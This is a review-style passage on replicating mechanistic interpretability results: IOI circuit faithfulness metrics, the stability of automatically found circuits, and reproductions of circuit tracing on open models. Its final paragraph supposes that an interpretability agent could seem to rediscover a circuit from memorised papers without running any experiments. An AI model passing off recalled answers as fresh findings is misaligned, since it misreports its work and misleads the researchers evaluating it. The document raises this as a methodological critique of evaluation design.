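The most studied circuit in a language model is also in GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). It performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts 26 attention heads in the circuit. Some suppress the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining one to the output.

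Its discoverers measured how faithful the circuit is to the full model by ablating everything else and computing

$$100\times\frac{F(x)_{\text{Mary}}-F(x)_{\text{John}}}{M(x)_{\text{Mary}}-M(x)_{\text{John}}},$$

where each term is a logit and both differences are averages over all prompts. The result was 87%. Miller and colleagues recomputed it while varying the method.

| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
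|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

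Some combinations gave results above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections at specific tokens, which best matches how the original study defined the circuit, gave a median well above 100%.

The last row of the table depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. A single prompt on which the full model's logit difference is near zero can dominate this second score, and Miller and colleagues found some prompts with values in the tens of thousands of percent. Even apart from these outliers, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

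Some of the variation arises because different ablations test different things. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences keeps this information. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another input. Three automatic search methods recovered the known circuit perfectly once the ablation used to find it matched the one used to define it.

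This defence does not cover every row. Averaging over more prompts doesn't change the question being asked, and neither does dividing before averaging rather than after. A figure of 87% therefore means little unless the study also reports these details. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a software library that can run many of the variants.

### Later studies of the same circuit

Several 2026 studies test new methods on the published circuit or the same task. They show which parts of the claim carry over, although they do not rerun the original code. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name comes first. In Pythia, they depended more on surface wording. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that faithfulness differs between the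 two name orders, and it suggests that a single circuit for the task is partly an average of two.

Which of two models has the smaller circuit can also depend on the faithfulness threshold. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an ordinarily trained model needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness on the task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. An adversarially trained model needed 1,000 connections for 70% and 2,000 for 95%.

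Even the full model's accuracy varies between papers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its prompts right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports 640 errors in 60,000 prompts, or about 1%. The most likely reason is that one study required the right name to have the highest probability of any token, while the other only compared the two names.

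Claims about individual heads have held up better. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) builds its test on the published circuit, with L9H6 and L9H9 at its core, and adds L10H7 as a head that suppresses copying. Ortu and colleagues found the same roles for these three heads using quite different prompts. Agreement between two tasks is better evidence about what a head does than a faithfulness score from one task.

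### Automatically found circuits under resampled data

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly use automatic methods. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections between components, and ablating each one separately on every prompt would be slow. Edge attribution patching instead approximates the effect of replacing a connection's activation a by its value on a changed prompt:

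$$S\approx(\tilde a-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

where L is the output measure, such as the difference between two logits. The derivatives for all connections can come from a single backward pass through the network. The method then averages the scores over prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether this procedure finds the same circuit twice. They used a refined version of the method on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each sample. They also repeated the search with newly generated prompts and with paraphrases. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits,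 which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

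Méloux and colleagues conclude that a circuit found on one dataset is statistically unreliable. The bootstrap results support this, but the other two columns suggest that such a circuit is much more reliable. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new prompts, so the first two columns should be similar if the prompt sets are the same size. The gap between them suggests that the experiments differed in some other way.

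The low scores also come partly from poor circuits. For Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI task, the circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for those from new prompts, so the bootstrap circuits would not explain the behaviour even if they were stable. In a related test on the Instruct version, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections. Two circuits of six connections that share five have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose.

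Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the prompts. In the Instruct model, some versions of the method produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit was below 0.1. On the later-year task in GPT-2 small, the researchers varied data and settings together and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, so the search was far from random, but about half of those 464 were in fewer than 10% of the circuits. The list of the most frequent connections shows four that were in more than 80% of the circuits, while a figure caption gives seven.

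Part of the instability comes from the model itself, because each connection's effect varies across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured these effects exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the average effect. With 100 prompts, the standard error would then be only 5% of the average. Approximating the effects increases this error, since the standard deviation of the approximate values often exceeds their average. Connections near the cut-off can then easily move in or out of the circuit, while the strongest ones stay. Reporting how often each connection appears across resamples would show which ones are stable.

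### When outsiders cannot see the activations

All the models above have public weights. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, outsiders can send prompts and read the answers, but they cannot record activations or ablate parts of the model. They therefore cannot reproduce or directly test any claim Anthropic publishes about a mechanism inside it. They can only apply the same method to an open model.

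*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feedforward block's output from its input, so they can replace the block. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also help predict the outputs of blocks in later layers. When the largest transcoder replaced the blocks of a small 18-layer model, the model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident.

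To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the remaining errors and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where a_s is the activation of the earlier feature and w is the weight of its connection to the later one. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the features that led to the next token. It leaves out why the attention heads looked where they did. An exact match on one prompt also doesn't prove that the original model works in the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. They generally did, with some deviations.

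Anthropic shared guidance on training transcoders, details of how it simplifies the graphs, and the code for its viewing interface. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then announced a library that applies the method to open models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe this library and use it to repeat two findings from Anthropic's work on Google's open model Gemma-2-2B.

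In one of them, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their usual value. The most likely answer changed from Austin (probability 0.44) to Sacramento (0.30). The other used a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan. When they multiplied the features for Spanish by −2, the model continued in English.

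These interventions show that the features can control the answer. They are weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because values of −4 and 10 times the usual activation may be far outside the features' normal range. Changing unrelated features by the same amounts would be a useful control. The graph for Dallas also contains direct paths from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the step through Texas is only part of the explanation.

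Two of the library's four authors also worked on the original method. EleutherAI and Goodfire provide more independent evidence because they wrote their own implementations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in a 2025 joint post by five organisations that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, but that the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Claude.

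The replications also exposed limits. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found useful features for the later-year task in GPT-2, but its account differed somewhat from an earlier one based on attention heads and feedforward blocks. Many features responded only to a narrow range of years, and one detected whether the year was odd or even, which doesn't help with the task. For addition, other research suggests that language models arrange numbers in a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate features for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that transcoders can break up a geometric structure that the model uses.

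*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with ordinary units instead of transcoders and obtained similar results, so not every finding depends on transcoders. This matters because sparse autoencoder features vary with the random seed, and transcoder features may too.

A study of an open model can also depend on a closed one. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label the features of Gemma-2-2B. Anyone can recompute the graphs, but the labels may not be reproducible if OpenAI updates or withdraws GPT-5 mini.

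These results on open models make the general method more credible, but they don't confirm any particular step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A technique that failed on every open model would deserve little trust on a closed one. A company could allow further checks without releasing weights by running prompts and interventions that outsiders choose and returning the results. Hanna and colleagues plan to offer this kind of remote access for open models.

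### What each kind of release allows

- Code alone shows which measure or ablation a study used and lets others look for errors. They can't expect the same numbers unless they can rebuild the inputs.
- Exact prompts show what the researchers tested. Dotsinski and colleagues could find the faulty filter and the leaked company names only because Ortu and colleagues had published their prompts. Templates also make it possible to generate new prompts, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reprints those for the IOI task.
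- Stored activations are enough to recompute CKA with another estimator or to shuffle the inputs. They don't allow ablations, which require running the rest of the model with the changed activation.
- Weights allow new prompts and interventions.
- Training checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, show when a mechanism appears. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training.

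The table lists releases that the studies or their project pages announce, along with what others have reported about them.

| Study | Release | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | code, with little documentation | inspect the calculation, but work out the settings themselves |
| Huh and colleagues | code, public image-caption pairs, precomputed features | try other measures without running the models |
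| Gröger and colleagues | code and a Python package | calibrate scores on new data |
| Koepke and colleagues | code | repeat the tests with other models |
| Klabunde and colleagues (*ReSi*) | code and trained models | test new measures on the same networks |
| Zhang and colleagues (REEF) | code | compare estimators on old and new models |
| Ortu and colleagues | code in several branches, prompts | repeat the interventions after repairs, and check the prompts |
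| Dotsinski and colleagues | one consolidated codebase | extend the tests to other models and wording |
| Miller and colleagues | AutoCircuit library | test one circuit under many ablation methods |
| Ameisen and colleagues | guidance and interface code, no weights for Claude | rebuild the method on an open model |
| Hanna and colleagues | library and transcoders for open models | trace circuits and intervene |

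*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which describes an automated system for checking interpretability research, points out that released code may no longer run, and that code that runs can still produce a wrong result. AI agents could make reruns much less work. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, lists an early version of software for replicating papers.

Famous circuits are a poor test of interpretability agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit from memory, including individual head numbers, and wrongly attributes the study to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model could appear to rediscover the circuit without running any ablations. A better test would use a new task or a newly trained model, with no published answer.
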